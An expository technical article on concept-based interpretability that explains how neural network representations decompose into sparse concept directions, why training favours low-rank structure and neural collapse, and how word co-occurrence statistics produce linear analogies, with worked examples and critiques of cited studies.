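# Why learned representations split into a few concepts, and how interpretable predictors use this

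## What does it mean for a representation to be built from a few concepts?

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that describes the inner workings of neural networks in terms of properties people can name, such as "striped" or "about tennis". Some of its methods explain existing networks. Others build classifiers that must base their decisions on named properties, so that a doctor or an engineer can check the reasons for a decision. All of these methods assume that a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers inside a network is a combination of a few meaningful parts.

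A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. A layer's representation of an input x, such as a picture or a passage of text, is the list of numbers the layer outputs when the network is given x. We write this list as f(x) and its length as d, so a representation is a point in d-dimensional space. Bau (2024) explains in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that studying one layer at a time makes sense because, in a network that passes information strictly forward, the numbers in one layer determine everything the later layers compute.

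The weights in those sums start out random. Training changes them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The loss need not include any term for stripes or tennis, and if these concepts appear in the representations, they are usually a by-product of reducing it.

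The simplest guess about where concepts sit would give each one its own neuron, that is, its own position in the list. Some neurons do behave this way, but many respond to several unrelated things. Concept-based methods therefore make a more flexible assumption, that each concept has its own direction in the space:

f(x) = A z(x) = z₁(x) a₁ + z₂(x) a₂ + … + zₘ(x) aₘ

Here aᵢ is the direction of concept i, a list of d numbers that enters the sum when the concept is present, and zᵢ(x) is the strength of that concept in the input. The matrix A, called the dictionary, has the m directions as its columns. The list z(x) is a sparse code if at most k of its m entries are nonzero, with k much smaller than m. Only the step from z to f(x) is linear. Computing z from the input can take many nonlinear layers, for example when detecting stripes from raw pixels. A feature is any component that a method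 finds in f(x), whether or not it matches a concept a person would name.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether representations of concepts add. They added a vision network's representations of an image of an elephant and an image of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the network's representation of a single image showing both. Over ten further examples, the match beat a baseline in the network's representations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88), so the additivity comes from the network rather than the images. Ten examples with two objects each are a small sample, and they don't show what happens when an image involves twenty concepts.

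### Three meanings of "few"

"Built from a few concepts" can mean that the representations span only a few of the d dimensions, a property called low rank. It can also mean that the dictionary of concepts is small, or that only a few concepts are active in any one input, even if the dictionary is large. A toy example in three dimensions shows how much these meanings can differ.

Take four concept directions: "striped" is (1, 0, 0), "furry" is (0, 1, 0), "outdoors" is (0, 0, 1) and "wet" is (1, 1, 1). Every input has exactly two of the four concepts, with positive strengths. A picture with "striped" at strength 2 and "wet" at strength 1 then has the representation

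2·(1, 0, 0) + 1·(1, 1, 1) = (3, 1, 1).

All three numbers are nonzero, and none of them alone reveals what is in the picture. Over many pictures all six pairs of concepts occur, and the points spread over six flat wedges which between them span the whole space. The representations have full rank and the dictionary is larger than the number of dimensions, yet each input needs only two concepts. Other arrangements give other combinations:

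| Arrangement in three dimensions | Dimensions filled | Dictionary size m | Active per input k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The four directions above, two at a time | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| "Striped" and "furry" only, both in every input | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten directions in one plane, one at a time | 2 | 10 | 1 |

Dictionary size is also partly a matter of choice. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) imagines a model that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. Six directions, one for each colour and each shape, describe it with two active per input, but nine directions, one for each coloured shape, describe it just as well with one active. A dictionary with a separate direction for every training example would reduce k to 1 but explain nothing, so how impressive a small k is depends on the size of the dictionary.

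Most measurements on real models estimate intrinsic dimension. A common estimator, TwoNN, takes each point's two nearest neighbours and computes μ, the ratio of the farther distance to the nearer. The estimate over n points is n / Σ log μᵢ, which is large for a high-dimensional cloud because the two distances are almost equal. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 38 for models whose representations have 768 to 4,096 numbers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of about 19 to 22 in all six models it covers, or 1 to 3% of the available dimensions.

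These figures are local, so they don't establish low rank. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) compares the local estimate with effective rank, which measures how many directions the whole cloud of points spreads over. As depth increased, the local dimension fell in five of seven models while the effective rank rose. The toy case shows how both can be true. Near a typical point, all the neighbours lie on the same wedge, so the local dimension is 2, while the full cloud occupies 3 dimensions. We would expect sparse concepts to produce low local dimension, but a curved sheet would give the same two numbers, so low local dimension doesn't establish that a representation is built from sparse concepts.

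The usual goal of concept-based methods is a large dictionary with only a few entries active for each input. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) work with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared space, so words can serve as concept directions for images. Their dictionary holds 15,000 one- and two-word phrases, more than the space has dimensions, and they recommend using about 10 to 30 of them per image.

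### The linear representation hypothesis, strong and weak

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions, so that f(x) is a weighted sum of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) divide it into two properties in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Decomposability means that one can describe a representation in terms of parts that make sense independently of each other. Linearity means that those parts are directions. A representation could be decomposable without being linear, in which case a search for directions would miss its parts.

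Smith pointed out that the usual wording doesn't specify whether all the features a network uses are directions (the strong form) or only some are (the weak form). Smith considers the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because even many confirmed directions are little evidence about the features researchers have not yet found. There are also known exceptions, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week.

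Along with the hypothesis, people often assume that each direction has a single meaning a person could grasp. This assumption is logically separate, because a network could consist entirely of directions even if many of them corresponded to nothing that anyone has a word for.

### Storing a concept and reading it out

Elhage and colleagues list easy read-out as one benefit of linear representation, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that storing features linearly and being able to read them out linearly are different properties. Linear representation means that f(x) = A z(x). Linear accessibility means that each concept i has a linear probe, a list of weights bᵢ, for which bᵢ·f(x) is within a small error ε of the concept's true strength zᵢ(x).

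Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the concepts "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not at right angles. With numbers filled in, let "cat" be (1, 0) and "happy" be (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. An input with "cat" at strength 3 and "happy" at strength 2 has the representation (5, 2). Reading "cat" along its own direction gives 5, which is too high by 2 because "happy" also points partly that way. They call this interference. The probe (1, −1) avoids it because it gives 1 on the "cat" direction and 0 on the "happy" direction, so on (5, 2) it gives exactly 3. The probe (0, 1) likewise gives 2 for "happy". So the concept directions need not be orthogonal to each other, as long as each probe is orthogonal, or nearly so, to the directions of the *other* concepts.

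This works because there are two concepts in two dimensions. In the earlier case, with four concepts in three dimensions, it breaks down. "Wet" is the sum of the other three directions, so any weighted sum that gives zero on "striped", "furry" and "outdoors" also gives zero on "wet". No linear probe can measure its strength exactly. But the information is all there. As long as strengths are positive and only two concepts are active, the strength of "wet" is simply the smallest of the three coordinates, 1 in the case of (3, 1, 1). Taking a minimum is easy, but it is not a weighted sum. (If strengths could only be 0 or 1, a weighted sum with a cut-off would at least detect "wet": the coordinates add up to 3 or more when it is present and to 2 or less when it is not.)

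The converse also fails. A successful probe shows that a concept is linearly accessible, but the representation may still not be a sum of concept directions. Suppose a network stored a concept of strength z as the point (z, z²). A probe that reads the first coordinate would recover z perfectly, yet the points lie on a curve, so they can't be written as z times a fixed direction.

Garg and colleagues prove that if concepts must be read out linearly, the number of dimensions required grows roughly with k² instead of k. They also construct dictionaries in which all the concept directions point almost the same way and each concept's probe is almost at right angles to its own direction, yet every read-out stays accurate. This requires long vectors; if all directions and probes have length one and the error is small, each probe nearly coincides with its concept direction. The distinction between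 probes and directions matters for sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite representations as sparse combinations of learned directions. These have one set of weights for reading features and another for writing them, and researchers have been unsure which gives a feature's "true" direction. On this account, both are legitimate but do different jobs.

### From word analogies to superposition

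Klindt and colleagues trace a formal version of this idea to Smolensky (1990), who defined a representation as superpositional if the vector for "A and B" equals the vector for A plus the vector for B. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig made the idea famous with an example in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013). In the word vectors of a language model trained only to predict the next word, they found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was very close to "queen". To measure such regularities, they wrote 8,000 grammatical questions of the type "good is to better as rough is to what?" and answered each by doing the same kind of arithmetic and choosing the word nearest to the result. With their largest vectors, they answered 39.6% correctly, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent.

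Later work made these results look less impressive. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that the method doesn't separate how consistent the offset between words is from which words are neighbours anyway. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard software never returns one of the three words in the question. When they removed that restriction, accuracy on a standard test fell from 0.74 to 0.21. The answer was now usually the second word in the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king".

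That result is weaker evidence against concept directions than it seems. According to *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), the offset is often too short to move the point away from its starting word, but a short offset can still have a consistent direction. Although the fault is in the test, its accuracy scores are still poor evidence for concept directions, and the king-and-queen example should count for less than it usually does.

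Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its current form in 2022. They showed that small artificial networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using non-orthogonal directions, provided that each feature is rarely active. This is called superposition, and the toy dictionary with "wet" in it is a small example. Their work made sparsity central to the idea and explained why single neurons so often respond to unrelated things.

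### Can the hypothesis be wrong?

After that the term spread quickly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers that used it in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers use the hypothesis to justify a linear method without testing whether it holds. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version, which is the one in common use, is almost impossible to refute. It claims only that some features are directions, so finding a feature that isn't one doesn't contradict it. Models also keep changing, so evidence from one may not apply to its successor.

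A single confirmed direction is enough to make the weak form true, so one could call that form settled and nearly trivial. The important question is which concepts are directions, and where they occur.

Their best example is OthelloGPT, a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. From its fourth-layer representations, linear probes could identify whether a square held "my stone" or "your stone", from the point of view of the player to move, with 99% accuracy. Probes for black versus white stones reached only 62 to 75%, which on its own looks like evidence against linearity, but only the definition of the feature differed. Elhage and colleagues had conceded that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features, and they offered three working definitions of "feature" without committing to any.

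Lee and colleagues propose specifying the model, layer, feature and dataset before claiming that a feature is linearly represented. The claim then holds if some linear probe predicts the feature on that dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. They also distinguish forming a representation from using it. A probe can show that a feature is readable, but only an intervention, such as adding a direction to f(x) and checking whether the output changes, can show that later layers rely on it.

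This makes individual claims testable. By the standard of Garg and colleagues, however, the criterion for formation establishes only linear accessibility, not linear representation. The curve (z, z²) would pass it without being a linear representation of z. A method that writes f(x) as a sum of directions therefore needs additional evidence that the sum is close to f(x).

### What concept-based prediction needs

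A concept-based predictor extracts z(x) and then makes its decision from the concept strengths, most simply through a weighted sum w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ. The best-known examples are concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use them to predict the answer. Only concepts with nonzero strength contribute to the sum, so a person checking a decision needs to read at most k terms, however large the dictionary is. Low rank doesn't make this check easier if hundreds of concepts are active at once. Bhalla and colleagues cite earlier findings that people best follow explanations with fewer than 32 concepts and describe an object with up to about 20 properties. Their method uses 10 to 30 phrases per image, which is in that range.

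Bhalla and colleagues state four conditions that together are sufficient for CLIP's representations to decompose into a few concepts. Each image or text must involve few concepts. The model must keep the concepts and discard irrelevant variation, such as lighting or a choice between synonyms. Its representations must be linear in the concepts, and an image and a text with the same content must have the same representation. Nobody expects these conditions to hold exactly, and the last one fails because CLIP's images and texts occupy separate regions, so the method first subtracts an average from each.

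To test whether CLIP's representations are linear, Bhalla and colleagues placed two images in opposite corners of a blank canvas and fitted the representation of the composite as a weighted sum of the two separate ones. The weights were each just under one half, close to a plain average. The cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors was about 0.76, an angle of around 40 degrees, so CLIP is only roughly linear. Its image vectors all point in broadly the same direction, so some of this similarity would probably appear for unrelated images too. On classification tasks, the sparse codes did nearly as well as the full vectors, even though they reconstructed those vectors poorly. Bhalla and colleagues take the part the codes miss to be non-semantic, but it might also contain concepts that the tasks didn't require.

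How the predictor obtains z also matters. A standard concept bottleneck model reads each concept with a linear probe, so it depends on the concepts being linearly accessible. SpLiCE instead solves a small optimisation problem for each image, which can succeed where no linear probe would. Both methods need a dictionary, but the data do not determine which one, because many dictionaries reconstruct the same representations equally well. Small changes to a sparse autoencoder's settings can produce very different dictionaries. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, show that concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders have the same geometry, a set of directions combined with non-negative strengths, and differ in whether human labels or reconstruction error selects the directions.

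Even a dictionary that fits perfectly may be useless for explanation. Smith gives the example of a program's loop counter, which has a clear role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A direction in a network could represent something similar. The equation f(x) = A z(x) would still hold, but a user who saw the corresponding entry of z become active would learn nothing about the picture.

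## Why does training squeeze representations into few dimensions?

Theorists can explain low rank better than sparse codes because they can follow gradient descent exactly in simplified networks. The standard simplification is the deep linear network, whose layers compute weighted sums with no nonlinear function between them. N such layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_N are equivalent to a single matrix, W = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁. The extra layers don't let the network compute anything new, but they change which W training produces.

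### Large directions outrun small ones

Any matrix W maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions and stretches each one by its own factor, called a singular value. The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values. If only three are much above zero, all the outputs lie close to a three-dimensional subspace.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how fast each singular value changes during training. A single direction is enough to see where their formula comes from. Suppose each of the N layers stretches that direction by w, so that the whole network stretches it by σ = w^N. Let g be the amount by which the loss would fall per unit increase in σ. A small change in one layer's w changes σ by w^(N−1) times as much, so gradient descent moves each w at speed g·w^(N−1). Since all N layers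 move together, σ moves N·w^(N−1) times as fast as w does. Multiplying the two gives

speed of σ = N · w^(2N−2) · g = N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · g

With one layer the exponent is 0, so a singular value's size does not affect how fast it grows. With two layers the exponent is 1, so a singular value of 0.1 grows 10 times as fast as one of 0.01, given the same g. With three layers the exponent is 4/3 and the ratio is 10^(4/3), about 22. The ratio is about 32 with four layers and approaches 100 as the depth increases.

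Training usually starts with small weights, so all the singular values grow slowly at first. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compares their later growth to momentum, with one singular value after another reaching a threshold and then growing quickly. If the first few are enough to fit the data, g drops to zero and the rest stay tiny. Hidden layers show the same pattern in a milder form. Suppose three layers together scale one direction by 1 and another by 0.001. If the layers share the scaling equally, as Arora and colleagues assume, each layer scales the two directions by 1 and 0.1, so the gap between them widens with each layer.

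Arora and colleagues tested this on matrix completion, where W must match the known entries of a matrix and is tested on the missing ones. They used a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5. With few known entries, products of three or four matrices predicted the missing ones much better than products of two, even though the set-up did not limit their rank. With many known entries, all depths did well.

The exact formula requires a linear network, tiny training steps, and near-zero starting weights that are balanced across layers, but the pattern is robust within linear networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) calls it a greedy low-rank bias and cites work in which it is strengthened by each of four factors: smaller starting weights, more depth, noisier training batches, and a penalty on weight size.

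Outside that setting, low rank is not guaranteed, and it isn't always desirable. In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) trained 4,084 small networks, some linear and some not, and tracked the stable rank of the narrowest layer, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. In 43% of the runs it stayed above 1.5 throughout, but 1.5 is still low, so I think this is only weak evidence against the bias. The 27% of runs at rank one are more informative, because fewer than 1% of them reached a low training loss. These runs were more common in deeper networks, and most were already at rank one when the measurements began, so the networks probably lost their other dimensions before they had learned anything.

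### Neural collapse

For classifiers, the theory predicts an exact number of dimensions. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that continue training after they already classify every training example correctly. In the last layer before the output they found four regularities, which together they named neural collapse:

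1. All training examples of a class converge to the same representation, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths, and the angle between every pair is the same and as wide as possible.
3. The output weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The network's choice of class is simply the class whose mean is nearest.

Two class means then lie opposite each other, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. The general shape is a regular simplex. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, note that a simplex with d + 1 corners fits in d dimensions, so K classes take up K − 1 dimensions. They can't take up more, because the class means, measured from their own centre, add up to zero, so the last one is determined by the others. A ten-class network with a 512-dimensional last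 layer ends up using nine dimensions, with about 96 degrees between any two class means.

Mixon and colleagues also proposed the unconstrained features model, which most explanations of collapse now use. It assumes that the earlier layers are flexible enough to put each training example's last-layer representation (its "features") anywhere. The model therefore treats the representations, collected in a matrix H, as free variables that training adjusts together with the output weights W. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) analysed this model with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They added a penalty on the squared size of W and H. If the last layer has more dimensions than there are classes, every global minimum has the simplex shape.

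When the output weights are fixed, the best position for an example depends only on its class. The penalty makes that position unique, so all examples of a class end up at the same point.

The table of scores is Z = WH, with one column per class. Many pairs W and H give the same Z, and the smallest penalty among them is proportional to the sum of Z's singular values. We can therefore minimize the loss over Z alone. This problem is convex, so the average of several solutions never has a loss above the average of their losses. Relabelling the classes doesn't change the loss. Averaging a best Z over all relabellings therefore gives another best Z, in which every class has the same score for itself and the same lower score for each of the others.

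Finally, adding a constant to all scores in a column leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, and the penalty is smallest when each column adds up to zero. That leaves

Z = s · (I − (1/K) 11ᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones, and s is positive unless the penalty is very strong. This matrix has rank K − 1. In the cheapest split W and H have matching geometry, so the class means form the simplex too.

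Training can produce collapse even without the penalty. Cross-entropy then keeps falling as the weights grow, so the outcome depends on the direction in which they grow. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proved that gradient descent in tiny steps still converges to collapse, at least from a special family of starting weights and when the number of classes is a power of two. From some starting weights, it can stay near other arrangements for arbitrarily long.

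The model leaves out the inputs, so it explains only why collapse is the best arrangement of the training examples. It doesn't show whether a given network can reach that arrangement or where new images end up.

### Depth can push below K − 1

In deep networks, the low-rank bias and neural collapse conflict, because collapse uses K − 1 dimensions and the bias may favour fewer. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) extends the free-representation model to many layers and shows that, with a weight penalty, collapse in all of them stops being optimal beyond two layers or two classes, because lower-rank solutions do better. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extends this result to cross-entropy. The penalty seemed to be responsible in both cases, but *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis,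 2026) shows that depth alone is enough.

In their explanation, L weight matrices and the matrix of representations are multiplied together. Each has a total size of 1, meaning that its squared singular values add up to 1. If r singular values share this equally, each is 1/√r, and the product of all L + 1 matrices has size r^(−L/2). Using fewer directions therefore shrinks the product less. But it also crowds the classes together, and the loss depends on the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes.

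For ten classes, the margin is easy to calculate for three arrangements: the simplex, opposite pairs along five axes, and ten points evenly spaced around a circle.

| Weight matrices L | Simplex, 9 dimensions | Opposite pairs, 5 dimensions | Circle, 2 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0048 |

Of these three, the simplex has the largest margin when there is one weight matrix, the pairs when there are three, and the circle when there are five. Garrod and colleagues prove that collapse is not the best solution with two weight matrices and at least six classes, or with three or more matrices and at least four classes. Collapse remains a local optimum, so training can still end there. They also prove that, as depth goes to infinity, the circle is best within a restricted family of arrangements where each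 class is a single point and all the points have equal length. Neighbouring classes on the circle are only 36 degrees apart.

Such solutions reduce the training loss by making the network more confident, but they don't classify better, and their smaller angles leave less room for error. To test this on images, Garrod and colleagues attached fully connected layers to ResNet-20, a standard image network, and trained it on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Attaching more layers lowered the effective rank, especially on the digits. Across 45 digit models, those with lower rank tended to do worse on new data, but the models that reached full collapse were an exception and generalised best.

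Width seems to be part of the reason researchers see ordinary neural collapse so often. The growth law only amplifies existing differences between singular values. Garrod and colleagues prove that with random starting weights and very wide layers, the scores at first move almost exactly towards the simplex, so the singular values grow at nearly the same rate. Once the scores are large, the simplex is stable. In the image experiments, wider layers generally ended with higher rank. Garrod and Keating offered a complementary reason in 2024, that collapse is more prevalent in the loss landscape than the competing solutions. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, may also contribute, since most of the networks in the original collapse experiments had them, but this is still a conjecture.

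### Collapse when the answer is a number

Networks that predict numbers instead of classes have no class means, but their representations shrink in a similar way. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) restate the four conditions for a target of t numbers. First, almost all the variation in a collapsed layer lies in t directions. Second, this part of the representation matches the target's structure up to scaling and rotation. Third, the layer's weights line up with the same directions. Fourth, a weighted sum of the representation predicts the target about as well as the whole network does. Rangamani and Unal found all four in several of the top layers, not just the last, in networks that estimated age from faces, speed and steering angle from driving scenes, and actions for simulated robots.

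In one dataset, the targets are four measured runtimes for the same graphics-chip program. The four are so closely correlated that they amount to about one number, and the collapsed layers had a rank of about one instead of four. With artificial targets of ten numbers that varied in only two dimensions, the layers' rank fell to two. So the rank depends on the number of dimensions in which the targets vary, which the network has to learn from the data.

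In these experiments, the weight penalty was necessary for collapse. On the driving scenes, a strength of 0.005 produced collapse, while 0.0005 or less did not. The networks that did not collapse also reached a low loss, so a low loss does not guarantee a low-dimensional representation. On artificial data, too strong a penalty collapsed the layers' structure but made predictions worse.

### Measuring dimension across layers

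In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated that the 512-number representations of a ResNet image classifier had an intrinsic dimension of 19. They then trained a second, nonlinear network to compress the representations to 19 numbers. Accuracy on 100 classes fell from 83.4% to 77.0%, so most of the useful information survived.

In 2019 Ansuini and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour estimator TwoNN to successive layers of image networks. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell towards the output. In language models, the estimated dimension also peaks in the middle layers. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension of LLM representations* (2026) reports this peak in every model it covers, and a second peak near the end in some, based on 50,000 passages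 of Wikipedia text. Researchers have often interpreted the rise as the network building abstractions, and the fall as the network discarding what it doesn't need.

The rise can't be real, however. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that standard layers can never raise the true dimension, because they increase distances by at most a fixed factor. For example, they can't turn a line into a filled square. Researchers already knew that the estimators give values that are too low in high dimensions, but hoped that comparisons between layers would still be valid. The proof rules that out, because a consistent error would not turn a flat or falling curve into a rising one. For language models, the true dimension is zero in every layer, since finite sequences of tokens give only isolated points.

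The estimates seem to track how evenly the variation spreads over linear directions. In the three language models that Schulte and Rügamer tested, near and far neighbours moved apart by similar amounts in the early layers, which brings the ratio of their distances closer to 1 and raises the estimate. An entropy measure of the spread across directions rose and fell almost in step with the estimate. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes another way the estimate can rise falsely. Points sampled from a very long, narrow sheet look like a line, and a layer that undoes the stretching makes the second dimension visible. The peak of 19 to 22 in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* is therefore better taken as a sign of how the points spread than as a count of dimensions.

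A more direct test is to discard dimensions and check whether the task can still be done. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025), in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, fine-tuned three networks, froze them, and used a random matrix to reduce the last-layer representations to far fewer dimensions. They then trained a linear classifier on the reduced representations. For comparison, they also reduced the representations with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variation.

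| Network and task | Full accuracy | Reduced to | Random matrix | PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, 100 image classes | 82.40% (2,048 dimensions) | 128 | 80.19% | 81.21% |
| Vision transformer, 100 image classes | 94.02% (768 dimensions) | 64 | 93.28% | 93.98% |
| BERT, relation between two sentences | 83.74% (768 dimensions) | 64 | 83.64% | 83.70% |

The vision transformer is the most striking case, because 64 dimensions give it almost the same accuracy even though a full simplex for 100 classes would need 99. So a linear classifier doesn't need a perfect simplex.

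Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov infer from the random matrix's success that the representations lie in a flat, low-dimensional space. I think this conclusion is too strong. Their method relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which applies to any finite set of points, however many dimensions they fill, and the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Well-separated classes that used all 768 dimensions could therefore pass the same test. The PCA results are better evidence, but they show only that 64 directions are enough for the task, and the representations may still vary along the others. The experiments also cover only the last layer and a single random seed, and Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov caution that language models may need more dimensions because they have far more tokens to distinguish than dimensions.

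### Few dimensions, but which concepts?

Under perfect neural collapse, every training picture of a dog has the same representation. In the notation f(x) = A z(x), the columns of A are the class means and z has a single nonzero entry. This is the sparsest possible code, but its only concepts are the classes, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular dog is wet. Rangamani and Unal define a collapsed layer as one that contains only information about the target. A concept-based predictor that used such a layer could recover facts about dogs in general, such as that they are furry, but not why a particular picture was classified as a dog.

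Real networks usually lose only some of the detail within each class, and they lose it gradually. *Low-Dimensional Structures in Deep Representation Learning II* (Qu, 2023) shows that the spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, shrinks from layer to layer in several networks and with three different loss functions. Earlier layers are therefore a better place to look for differences between members of the same class.

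Even if several concepts survive in a low-dimensional subspace, we can't tell from the subspace alone which directions represent them. If "striped" is (1, 0) and "furry" is (0, 1), the mixtures (1, 1) and (1, −1) span the same plane. Training may not determine the directions either. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) gives the collapsed solution only up to scaling and rotation. Rotating the representations and the output weights together changes neither the penalty on their size nor any of the scores. PCA doesn't help when "striped" and "furry" vary independently and by the same amount, because every direction in the plane then has equal variance.

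## Why do concepts come to lie along straight directions?

Representations can lie in a low-dimensional space without having a consistent direction for each concept. Suppose a classifier treats "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" as four separate classes. Under neural collapse, the four class means form a regular tetrahedron, whose opposite edges are perpendicular. The step from "king" to "queen" is then perpendicular to the step from "man" to "woman", so there is no common gender direction, even though the representations span only three dimensions.

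For two concepts s and t that each take the value +1 or −1, we can write the four representations as

f(s, t) = v₀ + s·v₁ + t·v₂ + st·v₁₂

This formula doesn't restrict the representation, because four vectors can always fit four points. Switching the first concept from −1 to +1 moves the representation by 2v₁ + 2t·v₁₂, where t is the value of the second concept. If the interaction term v₁₂ is zero, the step is the same for both values of t, and the first concept has its own direction. In the tetrahedron, v₁₂ is as long as v₁. To explain concept directions, we therefore need to explain why interaction terms are small. Theorists have looked for the reason in the statistics of the data, the training objective and the course of training.

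### Word statistics

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) studies word vectors computed from counts of which words appear near each other. Let M(i, j) be the probability that words i and j appear together, divided by what it would be if they were unrelated. The method gives each word a vector so that the dot product of the vectors for i and j approximates M(i, j) or its logarithm. The best fit in K dimensions comes from the K leading eigenvectors of the matrix being approximated. Each eigenvector is a pattern with one number per word, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the pattern appears in the matrix. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives one coordinate of every word's vector.

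Korchinski and colleagues assume that a word is a bundle of yes-or-no attributes, that every combination of attributes exists as a word, and that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, both values of an attribute are equally common. Attribute k then multiplies M by 1 + sₖ if two words have the same value for it and by 1 − sₖ if they have different values, where sₖ is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1.

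Take four words and two attributes, royalty with strength 0.5 and gender with strength 0.2. "King" and "queen" share royalty but not gender, so M is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. For "king" and "man" it is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, for "king" and "woman" 0.4, and for "king" with itself 1.8. The other rows of the matrix contain the same four numbers in a different order. Its eigenvectors are four simple patterns:

| Pattern over the four words | Eigenvalue for M | Eigenvalue for log M |
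| --- | --- | --- |
| Same value for every word | 4 | −0.66 |
| Royal against not royal | 2 | 2.20 |
| Female against male | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Royalty times gender | 0.4 | 0 |

The first three patterns of M give "king" the vector (1, 0.71, −0.45), "man" (1, −0.71, −0.45), "woman" (1, −0.71, 0.45) and "queen" (1, 0.71, 0.45). "King" minus "man" plus "woman" is then exactly "queen". The fourth pattern, the interaction term, adds a coordinate of 0.32 for "queen" and "man" and −0.32 for the other two. With it included, the same arithmetic gives a fourth coordinate of −0.95, while "queen" has 0.32, and the nearest word becomes "king".

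With log M this can't happen, because the logarithm turns the product over attributes into a sum:

log M(i, j) = Σₖ (δₖ + γₖ αᵢₖ αⱼₖ)

Here αᵢₖ is +1 if word i has attribute k and −1 if it doesn't, γₖ is ½ log((1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ)), and δₖ is the same for all pairs of words. No term mixes two attributes, so every interaction pattern has eigenvalue zero. The constant pattern has a negative eigenvalue, so dot products can't reproduce it, but analogies don't need it. This difference from M matters more when there are many attributes of unequal strength. If three attributes have strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the interaction of the first two has strength 0.72 in M and enters the word vectors long before the third attribute.

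To test this, Korchinski and colleagues computed word vectors from Wikipedia for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and tried 19,544 analogies in 13 families, such as singular to plural. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the nearest word in the whole vocabulary, including the words in the question. Vectors from log M were more accurate than vectors from M, and their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added, as the model predicts.

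The model also explains the older, puzzling finding that analogies still work after deleting the co-occurrences of the pairs that illustrate them, such as "king" with "queen". With eight attributes, the model has 256 words, and each has only one partner that differs in gender alone. Deleting those pairs changes 256 of the 65,536 co-occurrence entries, too few to disturb the leading patterns. On Wikipedia, deleting the pairs barely lowered accuracy. In the model, analogies also still worked when random noise was combined with the removal of 85% of the words.

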